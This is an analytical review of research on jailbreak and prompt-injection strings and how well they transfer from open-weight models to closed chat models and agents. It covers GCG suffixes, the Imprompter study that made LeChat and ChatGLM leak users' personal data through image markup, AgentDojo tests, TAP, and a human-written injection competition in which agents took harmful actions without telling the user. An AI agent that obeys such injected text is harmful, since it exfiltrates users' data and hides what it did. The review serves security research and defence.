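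| Success with any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

(The paper's text gives some different figures, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. The PaLM-2 column is also more generous than the others, because the researchers checked eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.)

For GPT-3.5, the success rate rises from 47.4% with the Vicuna and Guanaco string to 86.6% when a success with any of the strings counts. Less than half of the increase comes from counting this way, because the joined string alone reached 79.6%.

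For GPT-4, by contrast, no single string exceeded 34.5%, so the 46.9% does depend on having several tries. If successes had been independent, the three individual rates in the table would give a combined rate of about 65%, even without the other Vicuna string. The actual rate is much lower, so the strings must have tended to work on the same requests, probably because some requests were easier than others. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of plain requests, so the Vicuna and Guanaco string raised compliance by about 21 percentage points.

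The rates for Claude 2 correspond to 7 requests out of 388 with the Vicuna and Guanaco string, and 8 with any string. Claude 2 refused every plain request, so these successes are evidence that a string can transfer to it, but they are far too few to support the claim that strings transfer to closed models in general.

It is unclear how strictly the researchers scored these replies. They say it may take a person to recognise a reasonable attempt to comply, but Meade and colleagues describe the researchers' method as a search for refusal phrases. If that is right, some of the rates are probably too high.

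Zou and colleagues also tested open models, and their strings succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several. On one of these, Pythia-12B, adding "Sure, here's" to the request worked just as well, so the strings' success on that model is weak evidence of transfer.

Zou and colleagues also measured transfer at different points during the search. At first, the strings worked better on the closed models as the loss on the source models fell. In the second half of the search, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the search had begun to exploit quirks of the source models that other models don't share. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for new requests, on which strings with a higher final loss worked more often than those with a lower one. Success on the source model is therefore a poor measure of universality or transfer.

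### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues' main experiment used the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, with three new strings for each combination. They tried the strings on a wider range of open models, 13 in total, and scored the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. They reported the average rate of harmful replies over the three strings, minus the rate for plain requests. They used the same 25 requests to find the strings and to test them, which made the strings more likely to succeed.

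Transfer was inconsistent. The strings worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Strings optimised directly on Llama-2, Gemma or Starling models did not work consistently on other models, and often did not work well on the source model either.

Developers had trained the resistant models with preference optimisation (training on comparisons between answers), and most of the other models only with fine-tuning on example answers. Both kinds of training can teach a model to refuse plain harmful requests. But strings optimised on the models with only fine-tuning succeeded sooner and more often, and strings from other models transferred to them more easily.

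To compare the two kinds of training more directly, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-2-7B to imitate answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with preference optimisation. The imitation seemed almost as safe as the original when given harmful requests with no adversarial string, answering 0.2% of them, averaged over five collections, compared with 0.0% for the original. But GCG reached a high success rate on the imitation within the first few steps of the search, while the original was much slower and harder to break.

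This is good evidence that a model can copy another's refusals without copying its resistance to strings, but weaker evidence that preference optimisation generally protects a model. GPT-3.5 also went through preference optimisation, and Meade and colleagues confirmed that strings transferred to it, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenChat-3.5, which they classed with the fine-tuned models, resisted many transferred strings.

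Both sets of results can be right. Meade and colleagues reproduced several of Zou and colleagues' figures and say their own findings do not contradict them. They reject the broader idea that GCG reliably produces strings that work across most models. They do not claim that no such strings exist, and some of their searches reached the 24-hour limit before finishing.

### One hundred strings per request

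Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) report much higher transfer rates in *SALSA*. They trained a small neural network on 1,686 strings that GCG had found on three open models, so that it could generate similar strings quickly. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 100 strings and counted a success if any of them produced an answer that an automatic judge classed as a violation. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2024.

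Their results for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was not a source model, include smaller numbers of strings. The last column below gives the rate expected if every string had an independent 5% chance of working on every request.

| Strings tried per request | Requests with at least one success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
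| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are close, so most of the 96% seems to come from the number of tries, although the starting figure of 5% is uncertain because it comes from only 100 requests. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Meade and colleagues, who found almost no transfer to the same model. They averaged over single strings, and a single string from Rajput and Subramanyam's generator rarely worked either.

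The paper doesn't report the average success rate of a single string on GPT-4o. If every request were equally difficult and every try independent, a rate of 0.6% per string would be enough to reach 45% in 100 tries. If instead every string worked on the same 45 requests and none of the others, the average would be 45%. The actual average is probably nearer the low end of this range, as it was for Llama-2.

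Rajput and Subramanyam checked how much their generator added by instead drawing 100 strings per request from the original collection. This succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlap (24% to 42% for the stored strings and 36% to 55% for the generated ones), so the generator's advantage is uncertain. With both methods, strings found on small open models produced harmful answers from GPT-4o on a substantial share of requests when the attacker could try 100 strings per request.

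The paper doesn't include a comparison with 100 tries of the plain request, which would help show how much of this is due to the strings and could matter a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, 50% of the requests produced at least one reply that their judge counted as harmful. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at 42%. GPT-4o may not behave the same way.

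Rajput and Subramanyam also tested three more recent open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and succeeded on 100% of requests to each. The last two are much larger than the source models and belong to different families, so their results are evidence of transfer to apparently unrelated models. But the researchers caution that scores of 100% are saturated and can't be used to rank the three models or compare this attack with another. With 100 tries per request, a string that worked just 5% of the time could produce a score that high. The researchers conclude only that recent alignment training does not by itself defeat the attack.

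## The Imprompter study of production agents

Most of the transfer results so far come from attempts to jailbreak chat models. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open-weight models could make two commercial agents, Mistral's LeChat and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM, send details of a user's conversation to an outsider's server. This is probably still the clearest public demonstration of transfer to real products. The best string made LeChat attempt the leak in all 25 test conversations that contained personal data, but LeChat sent less than half of that data. Both products probably ran close relatives of the models on which the researchers had optimised the strings.

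### What the agent had to write

The researchers found that most of the existing agents they looked at could contact web addresses in some way. That is enough to leak data, because a web address can include words from a conversation, and whoever runs the server at that address can read them. The researchers set two tasks. In the keyword task, the agent had to pick out informative words from the conversation and send them. In the personal-data task, it had to pick out details such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and passport numbers, and add a few words about the subject of the conversation.

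Both tasks are harder than a jailbreak in most respects, although contacting a web address is an ordinary action that models don't generally refuse. Zou and colleagues' jailbreak strings only had to produce an opening sentence that the attacker had written in advance, and many different answers after it would have counted as a success. A tool call leaves much less room for error, because if the model gets the format wrong, the runtime treats the call as ordinary text and doesn't execute it.

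The attacker also can't write the call in advance, because its content depends on a conversation they haven't seen. The same string has to make the agent send a nurse's phone number in one conversation and a student's passport number in another. Fu and colleagues note that this is harder than making an agent book a hotel or delete data, since a single fixed call would be enough for those tasks.

### How the search scored a string

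Fu and colleagues built their search on GCG. They paired each example conversation with the complete call that the agent should make, and averaged the loss for the whole call over many conversations, so a string scored well only if it made the right call likely in most of them.

For the keyword task, the source model had picked the words in these calls, so the string only had to make the model extract the words it would already pick as important in a conversation. For the personal-data task, the researchers identified the correct details by hand, starting from a draft by GPT-4o.

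A small mistake in the format of the call can ruin the whole attempt, but the ordinary loss may not penalise it very much. Imprompter therefore counted the opening of the call, which was the same in every example, twice in the loss.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose string A produces the correct format with probability 0.9 and, once the format is right, the intended words with probability 0.05. For string B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.15. The complete call has a probability of 0.045 with either string, so both have a loss of 3.10. But the agent is three times as likely to start a well-formed call with A, and a call with slightly different words may still leak something useful. The extra weight gives A the lower loss, so the search selects A.

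### Which products the researchers could test

The researchers looked for products that could contact arbitrary web addresses and whose developers had published a model from the same family that would fit on the researchers' hardware. LeChat and ChatGLM met these conditions. The source models were Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, and GLM-4-9B, which has 9 billion. Because the researchers picked products where they had reason to expect transfer, the study can't show what share of commercial agents was vulnerable at the time.

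Meta's assistant did not qualify because its software removes any web address that the model writes. The researchers instead built and attacked their own agent on Llama 3.1 70B, a large open-weight model. The Llama results therefore don't show an attack on a commercial product, and they don't show transfer because the agent ran the same model that the researchers had used to optimise the strings. The abstract nevertheless lists Meta's Llama with LeChat and ChatGLM as an agent on which the attacks "reliably work".

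The researchers also did not test whether the attacks that used images in place of text transfer to commercial agents, because they found none that accepted images and met their other conditions. They altered six pictures so that PaliGemma, a small Google model that accepts images, would make the call, and it did so in 82% to 88% of tests.

All the results on products used one kind of tool call, image markup. ChatGLM also had a tool for opening web pages. The researchers found strings that triggered this tool on GLM-4-9B, but they report no results for those strings on ChatGLM.

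### How they tested the strings

For the keyword task, the researchers took 100 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. The products flagged two as harmful, leaving 98. For the personal-data task, they used 25 conversations from WildChat, a similar collection, in which people had asked for help with job, visa and other applications. WildChat's curators had removed some of the details, which the researchers replaced with invented ones. Each conversation contained 7.4 pieces of personal data on average. The search had not used any of the test conversations.

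Imprompter tried each string only once per conversation on the products because of usage limits. On the open models, it ran every test three times and averaged the results. The product figures are therefore success rates for a single string with a single try, which makes them more impressive than a similar figure from an attack that gets 100 tries per request.

However, the reported strings are the best candidates from a few searches. The researchers ran searches with various settings and kept ten candidates from each. They apparently chose the best ones using the same conversations that they used for the final figures. The results show how well an attacker's best string can do, but not how many searches fail.

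### Results on general conversations

A call is well-formed if the reply contains the right markup, which the researchers checked automatically. Precision, measured only on well-formed calls, is the share of words in the call that also appeared in the conversation. For the last column, GPT-4o judged whether the call captured any important information, and badly formed calls counted as failures.

| Product | String optimised for | Well-formed calls | Precision | Judged informative |
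| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeChat | Keywords | 84.7% | 70.1% | 66.3% |
| LeChat | Personal data | 90.8% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| ChatGLM | Keywords | 99.0% | 62.5% | 59.2% |

The keyword strings made LeChat produce a well-formed call in 83 of 98 conversations and ChatGLM in 97. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified about six in ten of all attempts as leaking something informative. Fu and colleagues consider this judge unreliable and trust the precision figures more, though these are probably too low because they miss some synonyms of words in the conversation.

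On ChatGLM, the string produced well-formed calls more often than it had on GLM-4-9B (99.0% compared with 89.6%), but precision fell from 77.1% to 62.5%. The researchers call the fall slight, but a drop of almost 15 points seems larger than that. They suggest precision fell because the products' replies often contained code blocks, search results or plots, while the conversations used in the search contained only plain text.

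For the middle row, the researchers tried the personal-data string on conversations that mostly contained no personal data. LeChat still produced a well-formed call nine times in ten, so the string seems to have triggered the call whether or not there was anything personal to send.

When an attack failed on either product, the agent usually replied with a plain list of keywords, so the model had apparently extracted the information and got only the format wrong. Occasionally it wrote the right markup inside a code block, and the chat displayed the markup instead of loading the image. It rarely replied with something irrelevant.

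### Results on personal data

In the personal-data task, precision is the share of sent terms that were personal data, and recall is the share of the conversation's personal data that the agent sent. Both measures count only well-formed calls. The researchers also tried a plain-English instruction that openly asked for the same thing.

| Product | Input | Well-formed calls | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
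| LeChat | Adversarial string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat | Plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Adversarial string A | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Adversarial string B | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

On LeChat, the string worked in all 25 conversations, though with so small a sample the true success rate could be as low as about 86%. A recall of 41.2% means that the agent sent about three pieces of personal data in a typical conversation. The precision figure somewhat understates the attack's success, because the string was also meant to extract a few words about the subject of the conversation, and these count as errors. If the agent sent a name, an email address and the word "visa", precision would be two thirds, although all three would be useful to an attacker.

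GPT-4o judged that the LeChat string revealed something about the user's purpose in 88% of conversations. (For the plain instruction on ChatGLM, the study gives 100%. That can't be right by its own definition, under which a badly formed call counts as a failure, because only 40% of the calls were well formed.)

The adversarial string's advantage on LeChat was that it produced a well-formed call in all 25 conversations, while the plain-English instruction did so in 11. That difference is too large to be due to chance. When the plain instruction did work, its precision and recall were both slightly higher than the string's.

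It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from the search, because the researchers optimised the string but not the plain instruction. Someone who rewrote the instruction a few times might have done better than 44%. The results on the open models suggest that wording matters a lot. On GLM-4-9B, the plain instruction for the personal-data task produced well-formed image markup 52% of the time, while the one for the keyword task never did. On the researchers' Llama agent, a plain instruction succeeded in 72.3% of tests, not far below the 79.0% and 81.6% of the two adversarial strings. Some models will follow such an instruction when it appears to come from the user, in which case using an adversarial string mainly makes the instruction harder to read.

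The rate of well-formed calls is not enough to judge an attack. On ChatGLM, string A produced a well-formed call in 24 of 25 conversations (96%) but leaked nothing. Each time, the agent sent a single term that came from the string itself.

### Where "nearly 80%" comes from

The abstract reports "a nearly 80% success rate in an end-to-end evaluation" for the attack on LeChat, but none of the string's results there matches this figure. The rate of well-formed calls was 100%, precision was 70.4% and recall was 41.2%.

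The closest match is the same string's 79.8% precision on Mistral Nemo, the source model. The paper's overview also gives 80% as the precision on commercial products, so the researchers seem to have carried over the Mistral Nemo figure by mistake, although they don't explain how they got 80%. They last revised the paper on 22 October 2024, three days after the first version, and the abstract still contains the claim.

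Most readers would misinterpret the "80% success" figure even if it were correct for LeChat. They could take it to mean that 80% of attempts work, or that an attacker gets 80% of the personal data. In the LeChat test, all attempts worked, and the attacker got about 41% of the personal data.

A better single figure for comparing the attacks is the share of all personal data that the agent sent, with a failed call counting as zero. Multiplying the rate of well-formed calls by recall gives an estimate:

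| Input | On the source model | On the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Nemo and LeChat: string | 47% | 41% |
| Mistral Nemo and LeChat: plain English | 20% | 21% |
| GLM-4-9B and ChatGLM: string A | 20% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B and ChatGLM: string B | 15% | 58% |
| GLM-4-9B and ChatGLM: plain English | 32% | 19% |

By this measure, the LeChat string leaked about twice as much as the plain instruction, on both the source model and the product. On GLM-4-9B, both strings leaked less than the plain instruction because the well-formed calls they produced contained little of the personal data. String A leaked slightly more than string B there, but on ChatGLM, A leaked nothing and B leaked more than any other input in the study. An attacker choosing between them by their results on the source model would therefore have chosen the string that failed on the product.

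### How far the products were black boxes

Fu and colleagues describe LeChat and ChatGLM as black-box agents, which is correct in terms of access. In both cases, however, the researchers had white-box access to a model that they believed to be similar to the hidden one. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the attack would work on any closed product, which the phrase "black-box" may suggest.

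LeChat may even have run the published model itself. Fu and colleagues label the product as LeChat with Nemo in their results, and Mistral's *Changelog* dates the release of Mistral Nemo to 18 July 2024, less than two months before they reported the attack. The plain-English instruction scored almost the same on Nemo and on LeChat, as one would expect from identical or nearly identical models, although 25 conversations are weak evidence. The researchers say only that they did not know the product's weights and that these were probably "not too different" from the published ones.

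If the weights were the same, the LeChat result shows that a string can still work with a product's hidden instructions, its formatting and the software around the model, any of which could have broken the attack. But it would not show that a string can transfer to a different model.

ChatGLM is the better test of transfer between different models. Fu and colleagues suspect that it ran a model much larger than GLM-4-9B and substantially different from it, which would explain why strings A and B behaved so differently on the product. The keyword string and string B still worked on ChatGLM, so the study contains some evidence of transfer between different models of one family. That evidence comes from only three strings, one of which failed completely.

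The researchers write that transfer "may not be possible" to a closed model that has no similar open-weight counterpart. An attacker might then search for a string directly on the closed model, but the researchers expect this to be extremely challenging without gradients. A product that returns only text doesn't reveal the exact loss either. *Fun-tuning* (2025), a later study, attacked Google's closed Gemini models using loss values from Google's fine-tuning service, so it doesn't show that strings transfer without a similar open-weight model.

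The study also tested each string only as the next message in the conversation, as if the user had pasted it in. Its figures therefore don't show how often the same strings would work from inside a web page or an email.

### Disclosure and Mistral's fix

Leaks through image markup were known before 2024. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, lists cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products, and describes the usual fix, stopping the chat from loading images from untrusted sites. Fu and colleagues added an automated way to find strings that trigger the leak without stating their purpose. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, also considers this the novel part of the work.

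Fu and colleagues reported the attack to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral responded promptly and classed it as a medium-severity vulnerability. On 13 September, it stopped LeChat from displaying external images, and the researchers confirmed that this blocked the leak. The fix changed the software around the model, and neither account indicates that Mistral retrained the model itself. The string may well have continued to make the model write the markup, but the markup no longer had any effect.

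Mistral recorded the change in a short public note that credits two of the researchers, Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes. In the note, Mistral points out that a user would have had to paste in the string and also give the model personal data, and adds, "No user was impacted and no data was exfiltrated." Mistral doesn't say how it established this.

The ChatGLM team was slower to respond. The researchers first contacted it on 18 September and tried several channels before they got an answer. When they published the study a month later, the team had only just told them that it had started working on the problem. Other products remained vulnerable to the same kind of leak for longer. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor reported one in Hugging Face's HuggingChat that an attacker could trigger with instructions hidden in a document or web page. According to PromptArmor's *HuggingFace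 Chat Exfiltrates Data*, Hugging Face had not responded to the report.

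## How far strings transfer to current closed agents

Imprompter's strings worked on two products that probably ran close relatives of the source models. Many closed products have no published relative that close. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues optimised strings on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, some related to it and some not. The strings often worked on larger Qwen3 models but hardly ever on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the reason is less clear.

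### The simulated workplaces

The tests took place in AgentDojo, a public set of four simulated workplaces: an office (with email, a calendar and files), a bank, a travel booking service and a team chat. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry the agent reads might contain the attacker's instruction to email a stranger. When the agent has finished, a program checks the state of the workplace, in this case by looking for the sent email. The attack doesn't count as a success if the agent promises to send the email but gets the address wrong.

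Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker tasks in each workplace, which gave 80 pairs in total. The attacker's text was a plain-English instruction with optimised tokens before and after it. The tokens were meant only to make the agent obey. Anyone who read the text would see what it asked for, whereas Imprompter's strings hid their purpose.

Without the adversarial strings, the plain instruction still succeeded in about 11% of tests on Qwen3-4B. The rate was about 25% in the team chat and 20% at the bank, but almost zero in the other two workplaces.

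The researchers made two kinds of string with GCG. They optimised each single-task string for one pair, as if the attacker knew exactly what the user would ask. They optimised each universal string over 18 pairs from three of the workplaces, for an attacker who doesn't know the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the single-task strings succeeded in 23.0% of tests and the universal ones in 24.1%, about twice the rate of the plain instruction. (As an earlier comparison showed, random proposals did about as well as gradients in this search.)

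### From Qwen3-4B to seven other models

The researchers ran the transfer test on 20 of the 80 pairs, using only cases in which the string had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. The source model's own rates in the table are therefore much higher than 23% or 24%.

| Model | Relation to the source | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Source model | 61.3% | 47.5% |
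| Qwen3-32B | Same family | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Same family | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning variant | Same family | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed, Google | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed, OpenAI | below 2% | below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed, OpenAI | below 2% | below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed, Anthropic | below 2% | below 2% |

This selection isolates transfer, but the rates overstate an attacker's success rate across all strings from the search. If the 20 pairs were typical, and strings that failed on the source model also fail on other models, the 24.7% for Qwen3-32B would correspond to about 9% of all single-task strings, and the 36.0% to about 18% of all universal strings.

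Universal strings kept more of their success than single-task strings did. On Qwen3-32B, they retained about three quarters of their success rate on the source model, while single-task strings retained two fifths. This fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that a search can overfit to quirks of the source model, since a string that has to work on many tasks is less able to exploit the details of any one task. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers ran the universal search only four times, so all the universal figures come from four strings.

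The study also doesn't report how often the plain instruction succeeds on the larger Qwen models. These models follow instructions better than Qwen3-4B, so they might have followed some of them even without the strings. Some of the 22% to 36% may therefore not be due to transfer.

The results for the closed models don't have this problem, because a low success rate with the string leaves few successes to explain. Each model faced up to 480 tries (20 pairs, four strings per pair and six tries per string), so a rate below 2% means fewer than ten successes. An attacker who gets only one try would have a very small but nonzero chance of success.

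All of this concerns models in a simulation. A real product might have extra protections, like Mistral's block on external images, or extra weaknesses.

### Readable attacks on the same agents

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a search that needs only black-box access. One language model writes attacks in ordinary language, another scores the agent's response, and the search continues from the best attempts. TAP runs directly against the target, so its results involve no transfer between models.

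On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of tests, nearly twice GCG's rate. On GPT-5, it succeeded in 4.5% of tests with single-task attacks and 4.7% with universal ones. The GCG strings transferred to GPT-5 succeeded in less than 1% of tests across the full set of pairs. GPT-5 therefore had weaknesses that the transferred strings mostly failed to exploit.

The average understates how many tasks were at risk. Across four separate searches, universal TAP attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for single-task attacks. None of the universal attacks worked on GPT-5 in the travel workplace, which the search had not covered.

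TAP's results depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. GPT-5 wrote them for the figures above. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. The comparison between GCG and TAP is therefore partly between a simple token search and a very capable language model, and it does not show that every readable attack beats every optimised string.

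### Suffixes from reinforcement learning

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (February 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write short suffixes to append to the attacker's instruction, rewarding it when the target agent carried out the attacker's action. The method needs no gradients from the target, and the targets were mostly closed models, so the results are only indirect evidence about strings optimised on open weights.

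The method succeeded on 58.0% of task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, with up to 260 tries per pair. Because those attacks were fitted to each target, another test is more useful for judging transfer. The researchers took five similar suffixes that had recurred in training and tried each one on all 949 pairs in AgentDojo. The table gives the number of pairs on which the best suffix for each model worked, and the success rates of two fixed texts without a suffix.

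| Model | Pairs, best of five suffixes | As a share of 949 | Plain instruction alone | Stock template alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 7.4% | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 5.6% | 3.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 6 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

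(The last two figures for Claude may come from a smaller set of tasks.)

Whether these counts show transfer depends on what text came before the suffix, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree about this. If the suffix followed the plain instruction, as the main text says, the best suffix helped a lot on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a little on three other models, and not at all on GPT-5-nano or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it followed the stock template, a more persuasive text that people had written earlier, as the appendix says, the attack did worse with the suffix than without it on all six models. The paper also doesn't make clear which model each suffix came from, so one of the rows may not involve transfer.

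In a cleaner experiment, Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes on GPT-5-nano for five banking tasks and then tried them on other models. One test set had 16 banking tasks with the attacker's goal held fixed, and the other had eight pairs of tasks drawn from all four workplaces.

On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the suffixes succeeded in 45.0% of tests on the first set of tasks and 48.3% on the second. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded in 1.7% on the first set and 55.8% on the second. A suffix from one developer's model can therefore work well on another's, but the success rate can differ by a factor of about thirty between sets of tasks. On the second set, the suffixes succeeded more often on both models than on GPT-5-nano itself, where the rate was 10.0%.

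The researchers don't give a rate for the instruction without a suffix on those eight pairs, so it is unknown how much of the 55.8% is due to the suffix. The attack also disrupted the user's own task. Gemini completed it in 6.7% of these tests, compared with 50% when there was no attack, so a user would probably notice.

### Attacks that people wrote

The largest published test of transfer between agents used injections that people wrote by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and with government institutes from the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave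 the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two extra ones, though models without image support got somewhat fewer. About half worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%), but only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Even that figure overstates transfer, because the organisers didn't remove attacks that had originally beaten the model they were testing. Of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, at least 22 must have been repeats of the 44 that had already beaten it, since at least half of those worked again.

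Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more easily attacked models. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to beat a robust model, and that almost all models share that weakness. Alternatively, participants may have found attacks on weaker models and reused the best ones on Opus 4.5, which would mean those attacks had been selected for their ability to transfer. The organisers acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated their transfer results.

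Hofer and colleagues cite the competition in support of their findings because it produced 95 successful attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the 95 are only the subset of successful Qwen attacks that the organisers chose to publish, and the number doesn't show how many others transferred. Qwen attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more easily attacked models, which probably include closed ones from Google and Amazon.

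Some attacks in the competition did work across model families. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But these texts were readable, and gibberish from a token search may not transfer as well.

### What developers report

The closed models in these studies are at least one generation old. Developers' own results cover newer models, but the figures here are for models slightly older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

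According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections is low, but it is hundreds of times the rate for direct ones, and an agent may read many web pages and emails. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

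Progress has not been steady. VentureBeat reports that scores on OpenAI's test of known attacks that arrive through connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, and said the related Fable 5 was similarly resistant to attacks on agents. If that benchmark resembles the one from the competition, it reuses attacks that people wrote against other models, and so measures a kind of transfer. In the competition, 16% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

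None of these results is reported as a test of strings optimised on an open-weight model and then tried on the closed one. A collection of known attacks could include such strings, but a single overall score wouldn't show how often they succeeded. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach according to how the model responds. A model that resists this kind of attacker would probably resist most transferred strings too, but an attacker that writes sensible text may never try the odd token sequences that a search like GCG produces.

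### Why the closed models resisted

Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap in their results mainly to differences in design and training between model families. Size alone doesn't explain it well. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, yet the strings still worked on it in roughly a quarter or more of tests. GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5, resisted them about as well as GPT-5 did. In the competition, models with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions were only slightly harder to attack, and this correlation could easily be due to chance.

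The June study can't show whether the strings worked less well on unrelated models because those models came from different families or because they were harder to attack in general. All the related targets were open Qwen models, and all the unrelated ones were closed models from three leading developers. If Qwen models are easy to attack with almost anything, the strings would work better on them even if similarity played no part. The competition gives some reason to think so, since Qwen3 VL 235B was the easiest of all the models to attack with the collected texts. Researchers would need results for an easily attacked model from another family, or for a Qwen model with strong defences, to tell the two explanations apart, and the transfer test included neither.

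TAP's results allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop GPT-5's robustness alone could explain. TAP searched on each model directly, and it succeeded about a tenth as often on GPT-5 as on Qwen3-4B. If the GCG strings' success rates had fallen by the same proportion, they would have gone from 61.3% and 47.5% on the source model to 5% or 6% on GPT-5, but the actual rates were below 2%. So most of the drop could be due to GPT-5 being harder to attack by any method, and the rest could be due to the difference between model families. This estimate assumes that GPT-5 resists readable text and gibberish equally well, which nobody has shown.

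Gemini 2.5 Flash also fits the robustness explanation. Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other closed models do. A simpler possibility is that Gemini 2.5 models were just easier to attack. The stock template, which nobody had optimised on Qwen, succeeded in 23.6% of Chen and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.2% of those on GPT-5-nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in the competition.

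Reasoning before acting seems to help a little. The reasoning variant of Qwen3-235B was more resistant than the standard one, by 3 points for single-task strings and 7 for universal ones. In the competition's rerun, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with reasoning and 35% without. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between Qwen and GPT-5. The competition's organisers also turned reasoning off for most models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which still had the lowest attack success rate. VentureBeat reports a small difference in the other direction for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

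Training aimed at prompt injection is a more likely cause. Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness varied much more with the developer and its training methods than with capability. The drop from 45% to 16% between two generations of Gemini suggests that developers can improve robustness, although the organisers didn't establish what Google had changed. This kind of training can fail against new attacks. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B specifically to ignore injections. Chen and colleagues found that five of six stock templates never worked on it and the sixth worked once in 32 tests, but their optimised suffixes worked in about 22% of tests.

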